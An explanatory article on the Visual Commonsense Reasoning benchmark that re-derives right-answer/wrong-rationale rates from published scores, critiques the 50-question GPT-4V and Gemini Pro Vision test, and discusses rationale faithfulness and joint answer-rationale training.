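# Right Answers with Wrong Rationales: Multimodal Models on Visual Commonsense Questions

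## The task and the four possible outcomes

Visual commonsense questions, such as why a man in a diner is pointing or what will happen next, require ordinary knowledge of people and the world in addition to what a picture shows. Researchers put these questions to multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text or choose among options. Some tests also require a rationale, a statement of why the answer is right, because a model can get the right answer by luck or from a cue in the wording that is unrelated to the scene. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test with rationales, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about film stills.

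One still in the dataset shows a robbery, and the question is why [person1] is pointing a gun at [person2]. The bracketed tags refer to regions that an object detector has marked in the image. The table lists the options in paraphrase, with their probabilities from R2C, the model that Zellers and colleagues trained on the dataset.

| Option | Answer | R2C | Rationale for answer b | R2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
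| a | Person1 wants to kill person2 | 1% | Person1 is chasing person1 and person3, who have just robbed a bank | 33% |
| b | Person1 and person3 are robbing the bank and person2 manages it | 71% | Robbers sometimes hold a gun in the air to get attention | 5% |
| c | Person2 has upset person1 | 18% | The vault behind them looks like a bank's, and person3 is waiting for someone to open it | 49% |
| d | Person2 is person1's daughter, and person1 wants to protect her | 8% | Barred windows and a counter usually mean a bank | 11% |

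R2C correctly chose answer b and rationale c. Two of the wrong rationales are odd because of how the dataset gets its wrong options. In rationale a, person1 is chasing person1. Rationale d, if the room does have barred windows and a counter, supports the claim that this is a bank about as well as the vault does, although Zellers and colleagues write that only c makes sense. A model that chose answer b and rationale d would be scored as having the right answer and the wrong rationale.

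### Where the options come from

The stills come from two collections of film clips, and a classifier filtered out the uninteresting ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a still with its tags and captions or descriptions of the surrounding clip. They wrote one to three questions about it, each with an answer and a rationale, for 22 cents a set. Each reference rationale is therefore one worker's reason for their own answer, and the worker sometimes knew things about the scene that the still does not show. The dataset has about 290,000 questions about 110,000 images. Answers average 7.5 words and rationales 16, according to the Visual Commonsense Reasoning website.

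The wrong options are correct answers to other questions, chosen by a procedure that Zellers and colleagues call Adversarial Matching. They used it because people who invent wrong answers tend to leave patterns of wording that a model can learn to spot without looking at the picture. Each correct answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so its text alone reveals almost nothing about whether it is right. Rationales go through the same process. A language model that saw only the options scored 27.6% on answers and 26.3% on rationales, against 25% for guessing. Visual Commonsense Reasoning's *VCR v1.0 readme* (2018) explains that the files list the question each wrong option came from.

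The procedure gives every possible pairing of a query *i* with a borrowed response *j* a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ · log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

Here q_i is the query, r_i is its correct response, and r_j is the correct response to another query. P_rel is a language model's estimate of the probability that r_j is a valid response to q_i. The first term is therefore close to zero when r_j fits the query and strongly negative when it does not. P_sim is a second model's estimate of the probability that r_i and r_j mean the same thing, or that one follows from the other. The second term drops as r_j comes closer to restating r_i, and λ sets the weight of this term.

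An algorithm then pairs queries with responses to maximize the total weight. It runs three times, once for each wrong option. In later rounds, the similarity term uses the closest match among the responses already attached to the query, which keeps the wrong options different from one another. The procedure also rewrites the person tags to suit the new picture, but the results don't always make sense. This is presumably why person1 is described as chasing person1.

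After trials with crowd workers, Zellers and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, values at which people still scored roughly 90%. The penalty that guards against accidentally right options is therefore ten times weaker for rationales. Suppose a candidate has a 0.99 probability of meaning the same as the right option. As an answer, it loses 0.46 (in natural logarithms), as much as if its relevance had fallen from 0.90 to 0.57. As a rationale, it loses 0.046, equivalent to a fall from 0.90 to 0.86.

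Even a strong similarity penalty would exclude only restatements of the reference rationale. It would barely affect a different but equally good reason, which the relevance term favours. Some of VCR's "wrong" rationales are therefore likely to be decent reasons, though the high human scores limit how many.

### Three scores and four outcomes

VCR has three scores. Q→A is the share of questions for which the model picks the right answer from four. QA→R is the share for which the model, given the correct answer, picks the right rationale from four. Q→AR is the share for which both choices are right. Guessing yields 25%, 25% and 6.25%.

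The middle score includes questions the model answered incorrectly, because the rationale stage supplies the correct answer whatever the model chose before. Zellers and colleagues' description can suggest otherwise, since it presents a staged test in which a model sees the rationales only if its answer was correct. In *question about QA-R*, Tang (2020) asked on the dataset's mailing list whether the input was the question, the correct answer and four rationales. Zellers confirmed that it was and added that the team had trained one model for each stage.

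Entrants to the public leaderboard do not know the correct answers to the test questions, so they submit four sets of rationale choices, one for each answer that might be correct. They must also finalize their answers before turning to the rationales, because the rationales contain clues about which answer is right.

On VCR, "wrong answer, right rationale" therefore means that the model chose a wrong answer, was given the right one, and then picked the rationale that fits it, not that it reasoned well and slipped at the last step. In R2C's case, two separately trained networks chose the answer and the rationale. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, object that this separation splits VCR into two unrelated question-answering tasks. They blame it for an example in which R2C picks the right rationale after a wrong answer.

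The three scores are enough to recover all four outcomes by subtraction:

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Q→AR | Q→A − Q→AR | Q→A |
| **Answer wrong** | QA→R − Q→AR | 100% − Q→A − QA→R + Q→AR | 100% − Q→A |
| **Total** | QA→R | 100% − QA→R | 100% |

A hypothetical model that scores 80% on Q→A, 75% on QA→R and 65% on Q→AR has the right answer with the wrong rationale on 15% of questions, the wrong answer with the right rationale on 10%, and both wrong on the remaining 10%. A model that guesses at random would get each of these two mixed outcomes 18.75% of the time and both parts wrong 56.25% of the time. A rate of 19% for a mixed outcome is therefore about what guessing would produce, and it is hard to interpret without the rates for the other outcomes.

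These are all joint shares, so their base is every question in the test. A conditional rate has a smaller base, either the questions the model answered correctly or those it answered incorrectly. The invented model gave a right answer with a wrong rationale on 15% of all questions, which is 18.75% of the questions it answered correctly (15 out of 80). The reverse outcome, a wrong answer with a right rationale, has a joint share of 10% but a conditional rate of 50%, because the model answered only 20% of the questions incorrectly. On half the questions it missed, the model could still pick the right rationale once it was given the right answer. Rates of right answers with wrong rationales are ambiguous unless their base is stated, including the often-quoted ones from a 2023 test of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on 50 questions.

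Researchers do confuse shares of all cases with shares of a subset. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, drew up the same kind of table for pairs of questions: a main question that needs reasoning (is the banana ripe enough to eat?) and a sub-question that needs only sight (are the bananas mostly green or yellow?). The model Pythia got the main question right and the sub-question wrong in 19.73% of all cases, or 28.27% of the cases with a right main answer. The paper's discussion gives the 28.27% as a share of "the cases" without that restriction, so a reader who takes the wording literally will overstate the share of all cases by more than two fifths. The difference is even larger for the reverse outcome, a wrong main answer with a right sub-answer, which makes up 17.40% of all cases and 57.6% of those with a wrong main answer.

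Other scoring schemes leave one of the cells empty by definition. For *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations that models write themselves, Kayser and colleagues (2021) make the simplifying assumption that an explanation for a wrong answer is always false, so a wrong answer with a right rationale cannot occur. They average explanation quality over correctly answered questions only, which gives a conditional score, and multiply it by the model's accuracy to get an overall, joint score.

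### What makes a rationale right

So far, "right" has meant that the model picked the option on the answer key. Two cases from the VCR literature show how little a match with the key can prove.

In one case, R2C correctly predicted that person2 was about to say how cute person4's children are. It then assigned 60% probability to a rationale in which person4 faces a crib, and 31% to the correct one, that person4 is showing person2 a photo. Zellers and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly inferred that there was a crib in the room. In the other case, an improved model built by Li and colleagues also chose the right answer but missed the reference rationale. They note that the rationale it chose also explains the right answer. VCR scores this case the same as the first, in which the model misread the picture.

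People use "valid rationale" to mean three different things. A rationale may match the reference, which is all that QA→R measures. It may be plausible, meaning a reader judges it true of the image and sufficient to support the answer. Or it may be faithful, meaning it reports what led the model to its answer.

Neither matching nor plausibility guarantees the other. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) point out in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* that several rationales can be plausible for one answer without being paraphrases of each other. Kayser and colleagues give the example of inferring that a girl is happy, either because she has a big smile or because her team has just scored a goal.

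Readers do not always find that VCR's reference rationales justify the answers. Kayser and colleagues had 12 people judge each of 300 reference rationales on this question. They answered "yes" in 51.3% of judgements, "weak yes" in 36.6%, and "weak no" or "no" in 12.1%. Marasović and colleagues ran a similar check on 244 examples and, counting a weak yes as a yes, got 87.16%, close to the 87.9% from Kayser and colleagues. A model whose written rationales satisfied readers 87% of the time would therefore be doing as well as the people who wrote the dataset.

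Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that human judges cannot test it, because people who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Answer keys cannot test it for a related reason, since they record only what a model should do. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that learns from human explanations to write text justifying the main model's decisions. This text may persuade everyone and still be unrelated to how the main model made those decisions.

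VCR's rationale stage is uncomfortably close to that example. The dataset's stated purpose was to test whether models answer correctly "for the right reasons", but the rationale choice comes after the answer, starts from a correct answer that the model may not have given, and in R2C's case is made by a separate network. It therefore cannot show what produced the answer. A high QA→R score shows that a model can recognise the reference reason for a given answer, which is worth knowing, but it does not measure faithfulness.

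Matching and plausibility are therefore measured differently. Multiple-choice scores measure matching, and tests that remove the image or reword the options show whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as words that the right rationale shares with the answer. To assess plausibility, human readers or another model judge a written rationale as a whole or check a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer) step by step.

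Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires changing something and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, alter the visual details that a model's explanation cites, then compare the new answer and explanation with the old. Even such tests are indirect, and their results can vary with the task and the model, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned yes-or-no verdicts; they wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and to ask whether that is enough for the intended use.

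## The published rates for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision

The best-known rates of right answers with wrong rationales, 24% and 26%, come from a small test in Wang and Zhao's *Gemini in Reasoning* (December 2023). The study covered GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, and Gemini Pro Vision, Google's then-new competitor. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates are now historical.

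Wang and Zhao tested the models on 12 datasets, of which only VCR included images. They used several datasets because the early finding that Gemini trailed the GPT models on commonsense was based on a single text dataset, HellaSwag.

The published rates come from 50 of the 26,534 questions in VCR's validation set. The prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples, and the models only had to pick an option at each stage, without writing out their reasoning. Earlier VCR models such as R2C had been trained on the dataset, and zero-shot testing had only recently become practical. A few months before, *IdealGPT* (2023) had found that models such as BLIP-2 could not handle the long prompt and the instruction to find the correct answer.

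Wang and Zhao set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, so that each model gave its most probable output. They counted refusals as wrong, so if a model answered correctly but refused to choose a rationale, that would count as a right answer with a wrong rationale.

GPT-4V scored 80% on Q→A, 72% on QA→R and 56% on Q→AR. Gemini Pro Vision scored 74%, 70% and 48%.

### The counts behind the percentages

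With 50 questions, each percentage point is half a question, so the scores convert easily into counts. GPT-4V picked 40 right answers and 36 right rationales, and got both right on 28 questions. For Gemini Pro Vision the numbers are 37, 35 and 24. Subtraction fills in the rest:

| | GPT-4V, rationale right | GPT-4V, rationale wrong | Gemini, rationale right | Gemini, rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
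| **Answer right** | 28 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| **Answer wrong** | 8 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

The two models got only the answer right on 12 and 13 of the 50 questions, or 24% and 26%. They got only the rationale right on 8 and 11, or 16% and 22%. These percentages match the four published rates, so each rate is the share of all 50 questions on which a model got one part right and the other wrong.

Wang and Zhao describe the 16% and 22% differently, as rates among wrong answers, but this cannot be correct. GPT-4V gave only 10 wrong answers, so any rate among them must be a multiple of 10%. Gemini Pro Vision gave 13, so the possible rates closest to 22% are 15.4% (2 of 13) and 23.1% (3 of 13).

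After a wrong answer, GPT-4V still found the right rationale in 8 of 10 cases (80%), and Gemini Pro Vision did in 11 of 13 (85%). Taken literally, the wording would wrongly suggest that the models seldom did this.

Both models chose the right rationale more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, where the rates were 28 of 40 (70%) and 24 of 37 (65%). There were so few wrong answers that this difference could easily be chance. For each model, the share of questions with a right answer and a wrong rationale is also close to the 22% expected if its choices of answer and rationale were unrelated.

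The rationale question in Wang and Zhao's sample prompt includes the correct answer, as VCR's own rationale stage does, so the 80% and 85% are not evidence of sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose GPT-4V had answered that the gunman in the image of the robbery was pointing the gun because person2 had upset him. The rationale prompt would still have included the correct answer, that person1 and person3 were robbing the bank, and GPT-4V would have had to pick a reason for it. Picking the rationale about the vault would show only that GPT-4V could connect a vault with a bank robbery after reading about the robbery in the prompt.

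The 12 and 13 cases of a right answer with a wrong rationale are less affected, because the rationale prompt gives the answer the model had already chosen. The model failed to pick the reference rationale for its own answer. Some of these cases may still be refusals, or choices of a rationale that was marked wrong but is a decent reason.

Wang and Zhao interpret the mixed outcomes as a sign that the models capture some but not all of the knowledge a question requires. This interpretation depends on how much the supplied answer reveals about the rationale.

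### How much 50 questions can settle

A sample of 50 leaves wide margins of error, which the usual calculation understates. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It can also include impossible values. GPT-4V got both parts wrong on 2 of the 50 questions, and the interval for that rate runs from −1.4% to 9.4%.

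For single rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms in z² pull the middle of the interval towards 50%, which matters most when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. Applied to the counts above, the formula gives these ranges:

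| Outcome | GPT-4V | 95% interval | Gemini Pro Vision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 42–69% | 48% | 35–61% |
| Right answer, wrong rationale | 24% | 14–37% | 26% | 16–40% |
| Wrong answer, right rationale | 16% | 8–29% | 22% | 13–35% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 1–13% | 4% | 1–13% |

Even so, neither model was guessing. A model that guessed would get both parts wrong on 56% of questions, far above the 13% at the top of the range. GPT-4V chose the right answer on 80% of questions, with an interval of 67% to 89%. That whole interval is above the 63.8% that *IdealGPT* lists for R2C, so GPT-4V was better than R2C at choosing answers if the 50 questions were typical.

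The mixed outcomes are much less certain. GPT-4V's true rate of right answers with wrong rationales could be anywhere from one in seven to more than one in three. The conditional rates are even less certain because they are based on fewer answers. GPT-4V gave right rationales after 80% of its wrong answers, with an interval of 49% to 94%. That range contains the whole interval for its right answers, after which it gave right rationales 70% of the time (55% to 82%).

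The test cannot show that either model was better. GPT-4V was ahead by 3 questions on answers, 1 on rationales and 4 on both together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which removes some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

The published percentages do not show which questions the two models differed on. In the case most favourable to GPT-4V, it got both parts right wherever Gemini Pro Vision did, and on 4 more questions. If the models were equally good, each of those 4 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all 4 would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the lead of 3 questions on answers and 1 for the lead of 1 on rationales. None of these is below the customary threshold of 0.05, and the question-by-question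 results could not lower them, because any other pattern would add disagreements in both directions and weaken the evidence. The mixed outcomes differ by 1 and 3 questions, so their probabilities can be no lower than 1 and 0.25.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap in accuracy between two models is usually about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of them and N is the number of questions. If this holds for VCR, a gap on 50 questions must be at least about 11 points for answers, 12 for rationales and 14 for both together to be distinguishable from noise. The observed gaps were 6, 2 and 8 points. Distinguishing gaps of that size from noise would have taken roughly 170, 1,900 and 150 questions, respectively.

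This does not mean that the two models were equally good. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian comparison that needs only the two overall scores. It first assumes that every accuracy is equally likely. Given these results, it puts the probability that GPT-4V is the better model at about 76% for answers and about 79% for getting both parts right. These probabilities favor GPT-4V but only weakly support ranking it above Gemini Pro Vision.

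The study's summary also reports that Gemini Pro Vision was worse than GPT-4V except on questions about time. Any such subset of the 50 questions is small. If 10 were about time, for example, one question would move a model's score on that subset by 10 percentage points.

The temperature of 0 does not make the results more precise either. It makes a run easier to repeat, but the 50 questions remain a small sample. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If researchers score those probabilities directly, the variance between questions is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every probability above one half becomes a certain success and every other one a certain failure, which hides the close calls and triples the variance to 1/4.

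### Larger samples and later use

Other researchers were already using larger samples of VCR in 2023. *ViCor* (2023), which combined language models with image models, compared methods on only 500 questions, citing the cost of GPT-4. *IdealGPT* used 5,000. A rate of 24% would have an interval of about 20% to 28% with 500 questions and 23% to 25% with 5,000. Neither study provides a more precise rate for GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision, because both tested other systems. *IdealGPT* also measured only the choice of answers, which cannot reveal a mixed outcome.

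There seems to be no published replication of the 50-question test. Wang and Zhao put their prompts and results in a GitHub repository called Gemini-Commonsense-Evaluation, which has a results file for each dataset, according to a copy of its description on ecosyste.ms. A reader could look in those files for details that the percentages don't show, such as how many of the wrong rationales were refusals and whether the two models failed on the same questions.

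*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, gives an account of the study that is more favorable to Gemini than its results. It cites the study for Gemini's "strong performance", particularly in "nuanced multimodal scenarios", but VCR was the study's only multimodal dataset, and Gemini Pro Vision scored lower than GPT-4V on all three VCR measures. The survey also describes Gemini as benchmarked against four language models and two vision-language models, but those counts include Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro Vision, respectively.

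### Error types and the separate review of written reasoning

Wang and Zhao also sorted the models' errors by hand. On VCR, Gemini Pro Vision had particular trouble recognising emotional cues in images, especially images of people, and these mistakes made up 32.6% of its errors. This weakness is plausible on a dataset of film stills, where many questions depend on what a character feels.

The 32.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the scores, though. Gemini Pro Vision gave 13 wrong answers, and 4 of 13 is 30.8% while 5 of 13 is 38.5%. Adding its 15 wrong rationales makes 28 errors, and the closest share is 9 of 28, or 32.1%. It takes at least 43 errors to produce 32.6% (14 of 43), so the errors must have been counted some other way, perhaps with several labels allowed for each one. The figure is safer to treat as a sign that emotion was a common problem than as a measured share of the wrong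 answers.

Separately from the VCR results, Wang and Zhao reviewed rationales that models wrote themselves on the 11 text-only datasets and judged whether the reasoning was logically sound and relevant to the context. They judged the reasoning of GPT-4 Turbo, used here as a text model, sound for 24.1 of 30 right answers and 21.3 of 30 wrong ones. The counts are fractional presumably because they are averages over the datasets. For Gemini Pro, the text counterpart of Gemini Pro Vision, they judged about 65.8% of the reasoning sound overall.

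GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning was sound for 80% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones. Converting these rates into shares of all questions requires the model's accuracy. If accuracy were 80%, about 16% of all questions would have right answers with unsound reasoning, and about 14% would have wrong answers with sound reasoning.

This review is in one respect better evidence than VCR about good reasons for wrong answers, because GPT-4 Turbo was explaining its own answer, not one supplied by the prompt. However, the review's standard was looser, since reasoning can be logical and relevant even when it starts from a misreading of the question. Misunderstanding the context was the most common error Wang and Zhao found in Gemini Pro's text results, at 30.2% of the total. The review also used no pictures, so it cannot show how often a multimodal model misreads a scene and then reasons well from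 the mistake.

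## What the benchmark's public scores show about the four outcomes

The scores on VCR's public leaderboard can settle much of what 50 questions cannot, because they come from the full test set of 25,263 questions. With that many questions, the sampling error on a share of about 20% is only half a percentage point either way. A copy of the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* website from April 2026 lists 122 entries, the newest from July 2024.

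The leaderboard reports only Q→A, QA→R and Q→AR, but the four outcomes can be calculated from them by subtraction, as with GPT-4V. The last three columns below are calculated this way and are not published figures. All numbers are percentages of all questions.

| Entry | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Right answer, wrong rationale | Wrong answer, right rationale | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C (2018) | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 11.6 |
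| UNITER-large, single model (2019) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 62.8 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4, four-shot (2023) | 73.5 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT4RoI (2023) | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| OV-Grounding (2024) | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| People (2018) | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

UNITER-large is a Microsoft model trained on pairs of images and text before it was trained on VCR. "Four-shot" means GPT-4's prompt included four worked examples. The teams behind GPT4RoI and OV-Grounding entered anonymously.

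Right answers with wrong rationales fell from 21.1% of all questions for R2C in 2018 to 6.4% for OV-Grounding in 2024, close to the 6.0% for people. About one in three of R2C's right answers had a wrong rationale, compared with one in fourteen of OV-Grounding's. The 24% and 26% from the 50-question study are higher than R2C's 21.1%, but their margins of error are wide enough to include it.

In every row, wrong answers with right rationales are more common than right answers with wrong rationales, whereas the 50-question study found the reverse. The gap between these two outcomes always equals the gap between the Q→A and QA→R scores, because each outcome is one of those scores minus the same Q→AR score. GPT-4V scored 8 points higher on answers than on rationales, so its right answers with wrong rationales exceeded its wrong answers with right rationales by 8 points. The leaderboard models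 in the table scored slightly higher on rationales, so their order is reversed.

A weak model can also have a low share of right answers with wrong rationales. BERT, a language model that never saw the images, scored 53.9% on answers, 64.5% on rationales and 35.0% on both together. Its share is 18.9%, lower than R2C's, mainly because it got fewer answers right. An anonymous 2021 entry called SG-QA-model got 70.9% of answers right but only 24.9% of rationales, about what guessing would produce. It gave a right answer with a wrong rationale on 53.2% of all questions, presumably because the team had only built a model for the answer stage.

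### Right answers barely predict right rationales

A model that understood a scene would probably get both the answer and the rationale right on the same questions. Comparing the three scores can test this.

The share of questions with both parts right equals the share with a right answer, multiplied by the rate of right rationales among those answers. Now suppose that being right on the answer does not change the chance of being right on the rationale. This is independence. The rate of right rationales among right answers is then the same as the rate among all questions, which is QA→R, and so

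Q→AR = Q→A × QA→R

R2C picked the right answer 65.1% of the time and the right rationale 67.3% of the time. If the two were independent, it would get both right on 43.8% of the questions (0.651 × 0.673). It actually got both right on 44.0%.

R2C's scores on the two parts don't determine its Q→AR score, which could have been anywhere from 32.4% to 65.1%. It would have been 32.4% if R2C had never got both parts wrong on the same question, and 65.1% if every right answer had come with a right rationale.

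The other rows of the table give much the same result. The figures below again come from the leaderboard scores by calculation.

| Entry | Q→AR under independence | Actual Q→AR | Right rationale after a right answer | Right rationale after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 43.8% | 44.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| UNITER-large | 62.5% | 62.8% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4, four-shot | 55.4% | 56.2% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
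| GPT4RoI | 81.4% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| OV-Grounding | 84.8% | 85.0% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| People | 84.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 88.9% |

In all six rows, the two scores are within one point of each other, and the actual score is higher. GPT-4's 0.8-point difference is too large to be chance on a test of this size. The models are therefore slightly more likely to get the rationale right when they get the answer right. GPT-4 got the rationale right 72.5% of the time after a wrong answer, only 4 points less often than after a right one.

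Only two of the 122 entries differ from the prediction by at least one percentage point. An anonymous 2021 entry called MUR scored 46.5% on answers and 46.0% on rationales. Its predicted score for getting both right was 21.4%, but its actual score was 25.6%. MUR picked the right rationale after 55% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones, so the test can evidently detect a link between the two choices when there is one. The other entry, from the University of California San Diego, scored 41.1% on both together, against a prediction of 40.1%. It appears to come from a team that deliberately connected the two stages, in an experiment described below.

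If a model's choices of answer and rationale are independent, the share of right answers with wrong rationales is Q→A × (1 − QA→R). This formula gives 21.3% for R2C and 6.6% for OV-Grounding, almost exactly the real figures of 21.1% and 6.4%. The drop from R2C to OV-Grounding therefore reflects that models got better at picking rationales, and is no evidence that they began basing their answers on better reasons.

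### Why the two choices are nearly independent

One reason a model can get the answer right and the rationale wrong, or the reverse, is that separate networks often choose the two, as with R2C and many later entries. A network trained to answer questions and one trained to pick rationales won't necessarily fail on the same scenes.

Separate training for each stage can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was a single model with no such training, and its two choices were still almost unrelated. The other cause is that the rationale stage gives the model the correct answer. If the model has misread the scene, that answer corrects the misreading before the model picks a rationale, so the same mistake is unlikely to spoil both choices.

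Even so, it is a little surprising that the two choices are so close to independent. Some stills must be darker or more crowded than others, and a hard picture should make both choices less accurate, whichever network makes them. The small overlap in mistakes suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the particular options, which differ between the two stages, rather than from the picture. The choices may also be positively correlated on some kinds of question and negatively correlated on others, which the overall scores would hide.

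For the human scores, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 200 of the test questions, and five different workers picked rationales for the same questions after being given the correct answers. *From Recognition to Cognition* counted the majority vote in both cases. The 6.0% therefore means that on 12 of the 200 questions, the first group's vote was correct for the answer and the second group's vote was wrong for the rationale. It cannot show that people answered correctly for bad reasons, because nobody in the study had to justify their own answer.

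The human row is also much less precise than the others because it covers only 200 questions. The Wilson interval for the 6.0% runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, and the interval for the 85.0% Q→AR runs from 79% to 89%. OV-Grounding equals the human Q→AR, and GPT4RoI's 81.6% is within the human interval. A majority vote of five people probably also scores higher than a typical individual.

### The same overlap in a closer study

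Li, Guo and colleagues, who had earlier objected to splitting VCR into two unrelated tasks, found the pattern in a different way. In *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2023), they counted how right and wrong choices overlapped in three models from the generation after R2C. About three quarters of the right answers went with the right rationale, as did about three quarters of the wrong answers.

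The scores that they print for the three models on the validation set allow a more exact version:

| Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Right rationale after a right answer | Right rationale after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 74.4% | 76.9% | 57.5% | 77% | 76% |
| VL-BERT | 72.6% | 74.0% | 54.0% | 74% | 73% |
| VILLA | 75.4% | 78.7% | 59.5% | 79% | 78% |

Li and colleagues take the right answers without right rationales as a sign that the models reach some answers by reasoning differently from people. They suspect that wrong answers with right rationales come from a shortcut, in which a model may match the wording of the supplied answer to a rationale without using the picture much. To test this, they removed the image or the question from the input.

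Their second lesson is more convincing than the first. The models missed about a quarter of the rationales whether or not they had answered correctly, so the misses after right answers need no special explanation and may simply reflect how hard the rationale options were. The models may well have reasoned in unhuman ways, but this miss rate doesn't show that they did.

The group also trained one network for both stages instead of one for each. The scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the network having twice as much training data. They conclude that the models handle picking a rationale the same way as picking an answer, although picking a rationale is supposed to require more common sense.

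### Passing the model's own answer to the rationale stage

Removing the supplied answer would test whether it is what separates a model's choice of rationale from its choice of answer. Ayyubi, Tanjim and Kriegman (2019) removed it in *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, only months after the dataset appeared. They objected that always giving the rationale stage the correct answer means assuming that the answering network never makes a mistake, and they wanted a single system that answers first and then justifies the answer it chose.

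The difficulty is in training, which traces a neural network's errors back through every step of the calculation and adjusts each step slightly. Picking one answer out of four is an abrupt step that can't be adjusted slightly, so errors in the rationale could not reach the part of the network that chose the answer. Ayyubi and colleagues tried four ways around this, all built on R2C's architecture.

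The first, called softmax, does not pick an answer. The answering part gives each answer *a_i* a probability *p_i*, and the rationale part receives the question together with a blend of all four answers:

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + p₄a₄

The blend combines the answers' numerical representations, not their words. If it used R2C's probabilities for the bank robbery example, it would be 71% the robbery answer, 18% the answer that person2 had upset person1, and small amounts of the other two.

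The second method, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the probabilities before blending and divides the result by a "temperature" that falls from 5 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. As the temperature falls, the blend moves closer to a single answer. The third method draws a single answer at random according to the probabilities. It avoids the abrupt step by using a reinforcement learning technique that estimates the average error over many such draws. The fourth replaces the two stages with a single choice among all 16 pairs of an answer and a rationale.

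Ayyubi and colleagues considered a comparison with R2C unfair because R2C is given the correct answer, so they built a new baseline with two separate networks. Its rationale network receives the correct answer 75% of the time and a random answer otherwise. They chose 75% because it was roughly the accuracy of the best visual question-answering systems of the time. The table gives their validation results, with the last three columns calculated from the scores. Here QA→R is the share of rationales that were right, whether or not the rationale stage received the correct answer.

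| System | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Right answer, wrong rationale | Right rationale after a right answer | Right rationale after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8% | 67.2% | 43.1% | 20.7% | 68% | 67% |
| New baseline | 63.8% | 56.4% | 38.2% | 25.6% | 60% | 50% |
| Softmax | 63.8% | 61.6% | 39.8% | 24.0% | 62% | 60% |
| Gumbel-softmax | 64.5% | 61.1% | 40.3% | 24.3% | 62% | 59% |
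| Sampled answer | 57.2% | 53.2% | 34.4% | 22.8% | 60% | 44% |
| All 16 pairs | 61.6% | 13.8% | 8.4% | 53.1% | 14% | 14% |

Gumbel-softmax had the highest Q→AR of the four and beat the new baseline on all three scores. Ayyubi and colleagues are too generous in concluding that their model learned to give correct answers for the correct reasons. The baseline is weak because a quarter of the time its rationale network works from a random answer, unrelated to the one the answering network chose. Compared with R2C, Gumbel-softmax scored less than a point higher on answers and 6 points lower on rationales, and its share of right answers with wrong rationales was higher (24.3%, up from 20.7%).

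The 6-point loss is the more useful result because it roughly measures how much R2C's rationale score depended on being given the correct answer. It may be an underestimate, since a blend always contains some of the correct answer, even when the model favors another one.

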